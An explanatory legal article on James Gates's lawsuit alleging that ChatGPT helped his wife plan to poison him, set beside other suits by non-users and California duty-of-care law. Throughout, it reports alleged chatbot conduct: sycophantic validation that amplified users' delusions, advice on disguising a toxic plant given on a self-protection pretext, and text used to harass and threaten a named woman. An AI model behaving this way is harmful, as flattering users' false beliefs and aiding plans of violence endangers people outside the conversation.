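# Chatbot harm to people who never used the chatbot: James Gates's lawsuit against OpenAI

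## What James Gates alleges and what has been established

*Gates v. OpenAI* is a civil lawsuit about a chatbot conversation that the plaintiff took no part in. James Gates, a cybersecurity professional from Charlotte, North Carolina, filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 5 November 2026 (case number CGC-26-641965). He alleges that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, helped his estranged wife, Cheryl Gates, plan to poison him in the summer of 2025. Police in Charlotte arrested her that October, and prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026. No court has found that she poisoned or tried to poison anyone. The public accounts of her conduct come from her husband's complaint and police papers, and she has not had a trial at which to answer them.

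Many earlier suits against chatbot makers concern harm to the user. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a Los Angeles case from November 2025, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of a 23-year-old user (McGuireWoods law firm alert, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). Gates is a non-user, meaning someone harmed in connection with a chatbot conversation they took no part in. Earlier suits brought by or for non-users include those of the estate of Suzanne Adams (Fortune, 2025) and the woman described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). What chatbot makers owe non-users is still an open question.

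A civil case opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts he expects to prove and the legal claims he thinks they support. He does not have to prove anything yet. In California state court, a defendant normally has thirty days after receiving the complaint to answer it or file a demurrer, so OpenAI did not have to respond before early December 2026. A demurrer is a request to end the case because the alleged facts support no legal claim. The judge assumes those facts are true when ruling on it, so the court could decide whether OpenAI owed James Gates anything well before a jury hears evidence on whether anybody poisoned him.

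### From the alleged poisonings to the lawsuit

The dates for 2025 come mostly from the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *Warrant for Arrest* (2025) and a detective's affidavit, a sworn statement supporting the warrant. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) and Court TV's *School therapist accused of poisoning husband's energy drink* (2025), both news reports from the week of the arrest, describe the affidavit.

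| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | Alleged research on poisons with ChatGPT begins; date of both offences on the warrant | Police papers |
| 12 July 2025 | First alleged poisoning | James Gates's account to police |
| 18 August 2025 | Second alleged poisoning | James Gates's account to police |
| September 2025 | James Gates finds a handwritten note about poisons | Complaint |
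| 29 September 2025 | Alleged research with ChatGPT ends | Police papers |
| 8 October 2025 | A magistrate issues the arrest warrant; James Gates applies for custody of the couple's two children | Court records |
| 10 October 2025 | Detectives arrest Cheryl Gates | Police statement |
| 13 October 2025 | A court reportedly denies her bond | News reports |
| April 2026 | Prosecutors drop the attempted murder and food contamination charges | Court records |
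| 5 November 2026 | James Gates sues OpenAI | Court records |

Accounts differ on when Gates began to suspect his wife. The Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, the most detailed report on the complaint, dates his suspicion to the note in September, months after an illness he could not explain. *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026), an article from the radio station My 99.5 tagged "AI-assisted", puts his first suspicion in July, when he fell ill after drinking sodas and energy drinks at home. The date matters because suspecting poison in July would have given him a reason to see a doctor and keep the can, and by September there may have been little evidence left to keep.

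The police file number may help a little with the sequence of events. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025) gives it as 20250901-1614-03, which looks like a date and time in the afternoon of 1 September 2025. If so, either James Gates found the note and went to the police on the same day, or the file began with something else. The second is possible because Cheryl Gates also faced misdemeanor charges of stalking and property damage, and Court TV found from jail records that these came before the felony charges.

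It is also unclear whether the couple shared a home at the time. The affidavit describes them as living separately, according to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*. Yet James Gates says he drank the suspect drinks at home, and the search that followed covered what My 99.5 calls the couple's home. This would have mattered a good deal in a criminal court, because any case about who tampered with the drinks depends partly on who had access to them.

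### The conversations as the complaint describes them

Cheryl Gates worked as a pediatric occupational therapist for the Charlotte school system. According to the complaint, she first used ChatGPT for work and household questions, then began writing to it about her marriage. The couple had been married for ten years and had started discussing divorce because of money problems, according to InternetUA's *Замах на вбивство через ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by the technology site Ars Technica. She used GPT-4o for these conversations, a model OpenAI has since retired, as Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* reports.

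James Gates's complaint, quoted in the Daily Pioneer, alleges that the chatbot "acted as an echo chamber and amplifier" for his wife's growing belief that he was spying on her and meant to leave her and the children with nothing. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds that the suit treats her belief that he was abusive as a delusion. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and validate the user beyond what the facts support. A chatbot that has only one spouse's account cannot check whether a husband is hiding money or following his wife, so a reply that accepts her account may feel supportive to her even if it is wrong about him.

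Gates alleges that she then asked the chatbot questions about poison. She presented a question about a toxic plant as self-protection, saying her husband might feed it to her without her noticing. Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show the chatbot explaining how dangerous the plant is and how someone might disguise it. When asked whether an autopsy would reveal it, the chatbot replied in part, "you're asking it for exactly the right reason."

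According to My 99.5, the complaint also describes step-by-step instructions for the alleged attempt, with calculations, advice on avoiding detection and the names of local shops. Law360 quotes the phrase "personalized plan". The broadest accusation is that ChatGPT "encouraged, planned and helped to execute and conceal" an attempt on James Gates's life. This treats the chatbot as close to an accomplice, a much stronger claim than that a user looked up dangerous facts.

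The two parts of this account are in tension. If Cheryl Gates sincerely believed, with the chatbot's encouragement, that her husband was a danger to her, then her questions about being poisoned may also have been sincere, at least when she first asked them. If self-protection was a pretext from the start, the chatbot's part in shaping her beliefs matters less and its failure to detect the pretext matters more. Both can be true at different points over several months. But the distinction will affect what James Gates has to show, because a design that worsens a user's fears is a different fault, with a different remedy, from one that gives out dangerous information on a thin excuse.

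### Why the criminal case ended

The warrant contained two felony counts, attempted first-degree murder and contaminating a drink. A magistrate issues a warrant on a finding of probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed a crime, which is a far lower standard than a conviction requires. In this case the finding rested on information that a detective gave under oath. In the second count, police alleged that Cheryl Gates put prescription medications in an energy drink "with the intention of causing a black out condition or incapacitation", while the first count alleged an attempt to kill on the same date. A prosecutor would have had to explain how an act meant to make someone pass out was also attempted murder, or point to another act.

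NTD reported that investigators relied on email, ChatGPT, Meta and Apple records for the claim that she had researched her plan, bought what she needed and tried to carry it out. They collected syringes, scales, medications and other items from her work space. James Gates gave them evidence that he had been incapacitated on 12 July and 18 August and that his drink had contained a foreign controlled substance. He had not gone to hospital or sought medical treatment. The Independent reported at the time of the arrest that it was unclear which drugs she had allegedly used.

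Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence, according to state court filings that the Daily Pioneer describes. My 99.5 reports that they could not prove an "overt act" and that the case lacked preserved physical evidence and medical documentation. Its article is tagged as AI-assisted, which is a reason for caution, and the Daily Pioneer confirms only that prosecutors cited insufficient evidence. However, the lack of medical documentation is consistent with what the detective swore in October.

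The point about an overt act also fits North Carolina law. To convict someone of an attempted crime, the state must prove that the person intended to commit it and took a step toward it that went beyond preparation. Research counts as preparation, and buying supplies usually does too. The conversations and the note are mainly evidence of intent and cannot by themselves show that anyone put anything in a drink.

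The reported lack of physical evidence is harder to reconcile with the affidavit, which refers to a controlled substance in the beverage, and with InternetUA's report that investigators found a residue at the bottom of a can. The word "preserved" may explain the discrepancy. Residue in a can kept at home for weeks shows that something was in it, but a defence lawyer would ask who had handled the can, when the substance got there, and whether James Gates drank from that can on either of the two dates.

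My 99.5 reports that Cheryl Gates faces no pending criminal charges. A dismissal of this kind is not an acquittal and does not establish that the accusation was false. It also does not bind the court in San Francisco, where James Gates needs only to show that his account is more likely true than not.

### What is settled and what is not

Nobody disputes that the investigation, warrant, arrest, dismissal and lawsuit took place. In a statement quoted by the Daily Pioneer, an OpenAI spokesperson called safety a top priority and said the company had banned the user and passed information to the investigators. OpenAI therefore accepts that the user had an account and that it acted against the account. This does not mean OpenAI accepts that the chatbot gave the answers described in the complaint, or that those answers broke any legal duty.

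The published statement does not give the date of the ban. OpenAI may have noticed the conversations itself and closed the account while they were going on, or closed it only after detectives asked for records. The alleged research lasted from 8 July to 29 September, and both alleged poisonings happened during that period. If OpenAI's own systems flagged the account in July, James Gates has a much better argument that the company could have prevented what followed. He will have to argue that OpenAI should have known if it first heard of Cheryl Gates from the police in the autumn.

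Documents support another part of the story, most importantly the screenshots of the conversations. These should be strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but a plaintiff chooses which screenshots to file, and a few exchanges from several months of conversation can be misleading. OpenAI may be able to produce fuller records, and detectives say they have also used ChatGPT records. It would help the company if the rest of the logs contained refusals, warnings or suggestions to call a helpline, and help James Gates if they did not.

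The complaint also describes a handwritten note that listed substances and dosage plans, some of them marked "lethal", and began with the reminders "clear all convos" and "log out of chat GPT". James Gates took the note to the police, so its existence does not rest on his account alone. If the handwriting is Cheryl Gates's, the note ties her to both the subject of poison and ChatGPT, which the screenshots alone cannot do, but it does not show that she acted on it.

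The remaining claims rest on James Gates's word and his lawyers' interpretation. He describes "cardiac symptoms, extreme jitteriness, shooting abdominal pain, severe weakness" and says he was too confused to write a coherent text message. InternetUA adds that he had noticed a bitter taste in his energy drinks and that one episode lasted three days. No doctor examined him, so there are no test results to distinguish poisoning from an illness with similar symptoms. Three further claims are inferences: that his wife caused the episodes, that she would not have formed or pursued a plan without the chatbot, and, as Law360 reports the charge, that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety.

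James Gates may find it easier to prove what ChatGPT wrote than to prove that poison hurt him at all, which is unusual for an injury case. In *Shamblin*, everyone agrees that a young man died, and the dispute is over the chatbot's role.

Cheryl Gates's own account is missing from the public record. A court appointed a public defender for her after the arrest, The Independent reported, citing the local station WBTV. When the lawsuit became public, her lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and the district attorney's office declined to comment. She is not a defendant in James Gates's San Francisco lawsuit, although almost every contested fact in the case is about her.

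As the complaint describes her, Cheryl Gates also does not fit easily among the vulnerable users whom chatbot safeguards are mainly meant to protect, meaning those treated as at special risk, such as minors or people in a mental health crisis. She was a working professional in her forties who had used the chatbot for routine tasks. Her husband's lawyers say that she had delusions, which would count as a sign of vulnerability if the chatbot or its maker could have recognised them. But in the conversation, they would have looked like the worries of a woman facing a bad divorce. According to My 99.5, OpenAI says that it has since expanded its crisis resources and strengthened ChatGPT's safety features. Crisis resources can help a user in distress, but it is less clear how they would have helped her husband.

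### What the lawsuit asks for and what it must prove

The complaint contains nine causes of action against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *She didn't act alone* (2026). James Gates seeks unspecified damages for physical, emotional and financial harm. InternetUA reports that he also wants the court to require ChatGPT to detect plans of violence against people. Such an order would affect many people outside this family, because OpenAI would have to look for threats to others in users' conversations. Company officers are not liable for a company's wrongs merely because of their position, so James Gates would need to connect Altman personally to the decisions he complains of.

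Claims that a company released an unsafe chatbot generally take the form of negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in his position, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused him actual harm. Without a duty the claim fails, however careless the company was. When courts decide whether a duty exists, they give much weight to foreseeability, which here means whether a reasonable company would have expected this general kind of harm to this kind of person. James Gates therefore has to show that OpenAI should have considered the risk of harm to someone other than the user, but not that it could have predicted a poisoning in Charlotte.

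Under strict product liability, which California recognises, an injured person need not prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective when it left the maker and that the defect was a substantial factor in causing the injury. In a chatbot case, the most likely defect is a design defect, a flaw in the product's design rather than in how one unit was made. A California jury can find one if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The order that James Gates reportedly wants suggests that the safer design he has in mind is a chatbot that recognises a plan to hurt someone and stops helping. These rules apply only if the court accepts that a chatbot's answers are a product in the legal sense.

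It is also unclear which state's law applies. OpenAI is a California company and James Gates sued in a California court, but he lives in North Carolina and the alleged poisonings took place there. North Carolina does not allow strict liability in product cases. If the judge applied North Carolina law to the injury, Gates would have to prove that OpenAI was at fault even on his product claims.

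## Other lawsuits brought by people who were not the user

Other people had sued over someone else's chatbot conversations before James Gates did, though such lawsuits are unusual. In the year before his lawsuit, OpenAI faced similar claims from the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Connecticut, from a San Francisco woman who says her former boyfriend stalked her, and from people affected by a shooting at Florida State University.

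Most plaintiffs in chatbot cases are users or relatives of users who died. Two users, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that months of talking to ChatGPT left them with psychosis, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group representing them. Charbel Habib, who sued at the same time, is the father of a 15-year-old user who died by suicide. Families like his can usually bring a wrongful death claim for their own losses and a survival action, which continues the claim the dead person could have brought.

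A company that sells a product normally owes some care to the people who use it, so harmed users and bereaved families argue mostly about whether ChatGPT was defective and whether it caused the harm. Lawsuits by non-users look much like theirs, except that a non-user also has to show that OpenAI should have considered people like them.

### The estates of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 at the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother, Fortune reported. The case, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, is named after the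 bank acting as her executor and was the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide.

The bank relies on conversations that Soelberg had posted to social media. It says they show ChatGPT accepting each of his delusions and building them into a world of conspiracies in which he was "a warrior with divine purpose". The posted conversations do not show him discussing a plan to kill his mother. The bank's case is therefore about what the chatbot led him to believe. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's suspicions and also gave her practical help.

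Soelberg's own estate sued as well, in federal court in San Francisco. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the estate's administrator, Emily Lyons, says the chatbot convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. She also says OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used. Both estates make the same claims: strict liability and negligence over the chatbot's design and lack of warnings, violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death, and a survival action.

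The killer's estate and the victim's estate have different advantages. Soelberg was a customer, which makes it easier to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care. But he also killed someone, and a California jury can reduce damages to reflect a person's own share of the fault. Adams did nothing that would justify such a reduction. She also never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use, so the company cannot rely on any limits on liability they contain. But her estate, like James Gates, has to persuade a court that OpenAI owed a duty to someone other than the user, in her case the user's mother.

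In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case because the Adams case was already pending in state court. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a parallel state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April, the date given in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He accepted that the cases overlapped but found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one.

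Judge Seeborg's reasons matter more to James Gates's lawsuit than the result. He wrote that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and violence toward others is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide by encouraging delusions and self-harm. He also reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew, or should have known, about the specific risk, and that OpenAI may have known different things about the danger to Soelberg and the danger to his mother.

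Seeborg's reasoning could hurt Gates, because many of the documents from the suicide cases will concern what OpenAI knew about users who were a danger to themselves, and these may not prove that it knew users might harm a spouse. Gates would do better with evidence that the company had seen GPT-4o strengthen users' suspicions of particular people around them. The ruling decided only whether the federal case should go ahead alongside the state one, not whether either estate has a valid claim.

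### Jane Doe and the account that OpenAI restored

A San Francisco woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026. Her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, had used GPT-4o, the same model Cheryl Gates used. In the *Complaint* (2026) filed by her lawyers, Edelson PC, Doe alleges that months of heavy use convinced him that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT scored him "as a level 10 in sanity".

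Doe says that after she ended the relationship, he used the chatbot to write dozens of reports about her styled as psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He allegedly sent such material to her family, friends and business contacts. In her account, the chatbot's text was the means of harassment, so she has a shorter chain of events to prove than James Gates, who has to connect the chatbot's answers to something in his drink.

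Doe has unusually detailed evidence of what OpenAI knew, because the man blind-copied her on his emails to the company. On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons", and it rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologised for a mistake. He then sent OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that gave Doe's full name, along with a long list of supposed scientific papers and a plea for someone to call him. The company treated the exchange as a problem with access to his paid subscription.

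On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She called the man her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", explained how he was using ChatGPT against her, and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing it carefully. She says that she heard nothing more, and that over the next two months the man left threatening voicemails, used ChatGPT to encode a death threat that he sent to her and her relatives, and texted her, "Who is going to kill you?"

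Some of this evidence is weaker than Edelson PC suggests. The complaint says that when an employee restored the account in August, it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Doe knows of those titles from a screenshot the user sent her in late September, and the screenshot does not show that the conversations existed a month earlier. The second title may have had nothing to do with violence, since several of his supposed papers were about unborn babies losing oxygen when their mothers have sleep apnea. Doe's own report in November is better evidence that OpenAI had been warned, because it named the user, the target and the harm.

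Doe had not seen the user's full conversations when she sued. Her lawyers acknowledge that their account of the chats comes from the reports and emails he sent, his own descriptions, and changes in his behaviour. James Gates has screenshots, but he is not known to have warned the company as Doe did.

Doe brings six claims, most of them versions of negligence and product liability. Negligent entrustment fits her facts most closely. It applies when someone supplies a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. Doe can challenge a specific decision, which was to restore an account after a safety ban. Gates would need to show that OpenAI knew something comparable about his wife while she still had her account.

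Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time. Doe sued the next day and then asked for emergency orders. According to The Decoder, she wanted OpenAI to block his account, stop him from opening new ones, tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT, and preserve his conversations for trial.

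Judge Harold Kahn granted part of this request on 13 April. He ordered that the man's "accounts will remain suspended" until a hearing on 6 May (Reason, 2026). He also ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers copies of the chat logs within four days (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The outcome of the May hearing is unclear.

The order is a modest precedent for non-users. OpenAI said that it had already suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, so keeping it closed was a small burden. Doe would say that the company had known since November. A judge issues a temporary order of this kind to prevent harm while the case continues, without deciding whether the company owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Still, the court restricted one person's access to a chatbot at the request of someone who had not taken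 part in the conversations, and it gave her lawyers the logs.

In the longer term, Doe wants punitive damages and an order that would stop ChatGPT from offering therapy or producing diagnostic analyses of identifiable people, The Decoder reported. She also wants OpenAI to warn the people whom its records identify as targets. James Gates reportedly asks for a chatbot that detects plans of violence. His wife's alleged plan illustrates why detection alone may not be enough, since a chatbot could recognise the danger and refuse to help without the intended victim ever learning of it.

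### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded several other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police arrested a student who had used ChatGPT before the attack. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida in May 2026. Madison Askins, a graduate student wounded in the attack, and Elizabeth Mall filed separate federal suits on 14 July.

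Joshi argues that ChatGPT answered questions related to the attack and did not recognise the threat they collectively indicated. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting and has said that the chatbot gave factual answers to questions that anyone could have researched elsewhere. The Askins and Mall complaints are 53 pages each, have consecutive case numbers, and describe OpenAI's corporate structure in the same words, so the same lawyers probably wrote them. However, the court assigned them to different judges, who could reach different conclusions on the same allegations. Both suits are less than five months old.

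The people shot in Tallahassee were members of a crowd, and there is no sign that the shooter's conversations mentioned any of them individually. This is a problem for these plaintiffs that James Gates does not face, because his wife's conversations were allegedly about him. Even if OpenAI had read every message, it could not have warned Chabba or Askins by name, though it could have closed the account or called the police. But nobody disputes that the shooting killed and injured people, whereas Gates has yet to prove that anyone poisoned him.

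Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight attorneys general mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, with examples that include encouraging paranoia and helping with violence. A state suing over misleading claims does not need to show that OpenAI owed a particular victim a duty of care, so these suits could lead to safeguards for non-users even if Joshi, Doe and Gates all lose.

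### The coordinated California cases

Many of the lawsuits filed in California's state courts are now coordinated as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Coordination puts similar cases from different counties before one judge, who handles the shared legal questions and the exchange of evidence. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate case and has to prove their own injury.

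The group began with eight cases. Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs asked for coordination in November 2025, describing the eight as cases about consumers "injured or killed through use" of ChatGPT. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists twelve cases, because the court had received notice of four more before the hearing and included them:

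- the original eight: *Fox*, *Shamblin*, *Madden*, *Brooks*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Irwin* and *Raine*
- the four additions: *First County Bank*, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*

*First County Bank*, the Adams case, appears to be the only one of the twelve brought for someone who was not a user. OpenAI supported coordination, but the bank opposed it, as did Matthew Raine, whose family's case concerns the suicide of a teenage user. Coordination can delay a plaintiff who is ready to proceed. The bank had an additional reason for concern because the judge would handle its case, which involves a killing, alongside a much larger number of cases about suicides and mental health injuries.

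Murphy's order also paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. During the pause, OpenAI could not file challenges to the complaints, and neither side could ask the court to settle disputes over evidence. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, then approved the coordination and based the cases in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

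By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local report that appears to draw on the broadcaster KQED. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would take it outside strict product liability. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. No trial date or ruling on whether OpenAI owed a duty to Adams had become public by then.

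Nobody has publicly confirmed whether James Gates has joined the proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix include his lawsuit among four that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed in San Francisco in mid-October, and report that the group expected the new cases to join. But Tech Justice Law's announcement covers only the Habib, Hill and Works cases. Habib has since joined the proceeding.

Sources disagree about the date of Gates's lawsuit. Court records give 5 November, and news coverage followed that week. Bernard and Hendrix give 14 October and link to a copy of the complaint in an article published on 18 October, so a version of it existed almost three weeks before the date in the court records. Gates's lawyers may have submitted the complaint in October and had it formally entered later, or they may have filed it twice. OpenAI had thirty days to respond after receiving the complaint, so its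 deadline could have fallen before December.

Joining the group would probably help Gates get evidence, because its plaintiffs are seeking material about how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o, and he could use it without having to seek it alone. But he would have to wait for the group's timetable, and a ruling in the Adams case on what OpenAI owes non-users could settle much of his own case before anyone examined the facts in Charlotte. The Florida shooting cases cannot join because the proceeding covers only California state courts.

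### Is this the tenth homicide?

The headline in Tom's Guide wrongly counts the Gates case as the tenth homicide in under two years in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part. Gates is alive, and his lawsuit alleges an attempted killing.

The headline's number is also hard to reproduce. One person died in the Adams case, two in the Florida State University shooting, and eight in the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which has also led to lawsuits against OpenAI. That makes eleven deaths in three events, not counting the Gates case. The headline may include killings that led to criminal cases or news reports but not to a lawsuit against OpenAI. That would be a reasonable way to count accusations, but it would not mean that ten victims or families had sued.

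The number of accusations is a poor guide to how often chatbots contribute to violence. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some of them will commit violent crimes whatever the chatbot does. Investigators now routinely look at suspects' conversations, so accusations would rise even if chatbots contributed to no more violence than before.

### How the cases compare

The table compares Gates's lawsuit with the others brought by people who were not the user. Most entries other than the deaths and OpenAI's emails are the plaintiffs' allegations. "Prior notice" means a warning or safety flag that reached OpenAI before the harm, not counting the conversations with the chatbot.

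| Case | Was the user in evident crisis? | Was the target named in the chats? | Did OpenAI have prior notice? | Did the plaintiff survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Not clearly; he says his wife had delusions | She allegedly wrote about her husband | None known; date of the ban unpublished | Yes |
| Adams estate | Yes, months of paranoid delusions | His mother featured in the delusions; no plan in the posted chats | None known | No; her estate is suing |
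| Doe | Yes, delusions and frantic emails to OpenAI | Yes, by full name in the reports | Yes, an August 2025 flag and her own November report | Yes |
| Florida State University | Disputed; plaintiffs point to warning signs | No individual known | None known | Askins did; Joshi is suing over her husband's death |

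## The view that a maker owes non-users the same care as users

A company that releases a product must take reasonable care towards everyone it may foreseeably injure, whether or not they are customers. American courts have applied this principle to cars and industrial materials for decades. If the brakes on a new car fail and it hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the manufacturer on much the same terms as the driver. Lawyers for non-users argue that the same principle should apply to chatbot makers.

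On this view, a non-user may even deserve more protection than a user, because a user can read OpenAI's warnings, compare ChatGPT with other chatbots, and stop if the answers become strange. James Gates could not do any of this because he did not know the conversations were taking place.

If OpenAI owed Gates the same care it owes its users, it would only have to take the precautions that a reasonable company would take against harm to people around those users, not guarantee his safety.

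### California's general duty

The starting point in California is section 1714 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872 and makes everyone responsible for "an injury occasioned to another by his want of ordinary care or skill". The word "another" is not limited to customers.

In the leading case on section 1714, James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment in 1963 when the cracked porcelain handle of a bathroom tap broke in his hand, cutting tendons and a nerve. Christian had told her landlord about the crack but had not told Rowland. Under the older rules, a social guest generally had to accept the risks of a home's existing condition, so a trial judge ruled for Christian without a trial.

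The California Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Peters (1968), in *Rowland v. Christian*, wrote that courts should make exceptions to section 1714 only where public policy clearly supports them. He thought an injured person's status as a guest or trespasser was a poor reason for an exception, since a person's life is no less worth protecting because they came uninvited. Gates can make a similar argument about someone who never opened a ChatGPT account.

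*Rowland* therefore helps Gates before anyone weighs the facts, because he can start from a general duty and OpenAI has to explain why chatbot makers should be exempt. But the general duty applies only if OpenAI's own conduct created the danger. OpenAI can dispute that by arguing that it merely failed to stop someone else.

### The *Rowland* factors

Peters listed seven main considerations for deciding whether to make an exception. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the same court said judges should apply them to a general category of conduct rather than the details of one accident. In Gates's case, the category might be the design of chatbots that encourage users' hostility towards other people or help them plan violence.

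The first question is whether harm to the plaintiff was foreseeable, and Gates has some good evidence that it was. In May 2025, two months before the alleged poisonings began, OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too eager to please, which included validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents families of the Tumbler Ridge shooting victims, alleges that in June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the future shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". A company that searches conversations for planned violence has evidently foreseen that some users will plan it. The monitoring is weaker evidence that OpenAI expected the chatbot itself to make those users more dangerous.

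Gates's facts look weakest on the second factor, the degree of certainty that the plaintiff suffered injury. He has no medical records from either alleged poisoning. However, courts mainly use this factor to screen out injuries that are hard to verify by their nature, such as distress, and poisoning is a physical injury. The judge would also assume on a demurrer that the poisonings happened. The missing records are likely to hurt Gates more at trial than in the argument about duty.

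OpenAI's best argument is that its conduct was not closely connected to the injury. Even on Gates's account, his wife had to decide to poison him, obtain what she needed, and put it in his drink. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), California's Court of Appeal rejected a claim largely because the connection was similarly indirect. A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, had crashed into a family's car, and the family argued that Apple should have prevented drivers from using the app. The court found that the driver had directly put the family in danger and that nothing Apple did had induced his reckless driving.

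Gates would reply that ChatGPT did induce his wife's conduct, because it allegedly fed her suspicions and gave her a personalised plan. FaceTime, by contrast, took no part in the driver's decision to use it on a highway. The factor therefore depends heavily on what the conversations contain. The case resembles *Modisette* if she used a false story to extract facts, but it looks quite different if the chatbot supplied part of her motive.

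To assess moral blame, courts tend to ask whether the defendant knew of the risk, profited from it, and had more control over it than the victim. OpenAI designed the model and earned money from its use, while Gates had no control over it. But nothing public shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about his wife's conversations at the time, and most people would blame a poisoner far more than the maker of a chatbot she consulted.

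The policy of preventing future harm favours Gates if liability would lead to safer chatbots. Only OpenAI can change how its models respond to a user who describes a spouse as an enemy and then asks about poison. It already has reasons to do so, including bad publicity and lawsuits by users, but these may be insufficient. A company worried only about lawsuits by users would focus on suicide and psychosis and have less reason to work on dangers to people outside the conversation.

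The sixth factor is the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community. People ask whether a plant is poisonous because they have a toddler or a dog, or because they are writing a detective story. Some really are afraid of a violent partner. If OpenAI had to pay whenever such a question preceded a crime, it might refuse many harmless requests or report innocent users to the police. Gates can answer that the duty requires only reasonable precautions, and that OpenAI already trains its models to refuse some requests and monitors accounts for violence, so the extra burden would be to do this competently. This is a fair answer about the burden on OpenAI, but it does less to address the harm to people wrongly refused or reported.

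Finally, a judge would consider the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance for the risk. Some insurers have been trying to avoid it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If cover becomes scarce, OpenAI can argue that a new duty would expose it to losses it cannot insure. The counterargument is that a large company can spread such losses across its customers more easily than an injured stranger can bear them alone.

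The outcome is uncertain, but California law supports Gates more than the unusual facts might suggest. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), the state's Supreme Court applied the *Rowland* factors to people who fell ill from asbestos that workers had carried home on their clothes. It held that companies using asbestos owed a duty to members of the workers' households, even though they had never worked with it. The court limited the duty to household members to keep the number of potential plaintiffs manageable.

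A similar limit could make a duty to non-users easier for a judge to accept. It might cover Suzanne Adams, who lived with her son, and perhaps James Gates, depending on whether he and his wife still shared a home. It would exclude the people shot in Tallahassee. But the limit would be odd for chatbots, because people can use them to plan violence against anyone, whereas asbestos dust on work clothes is mostly a danger at home. The workers in *Kesner* also carried the dust home without meaning to hurt anyone.

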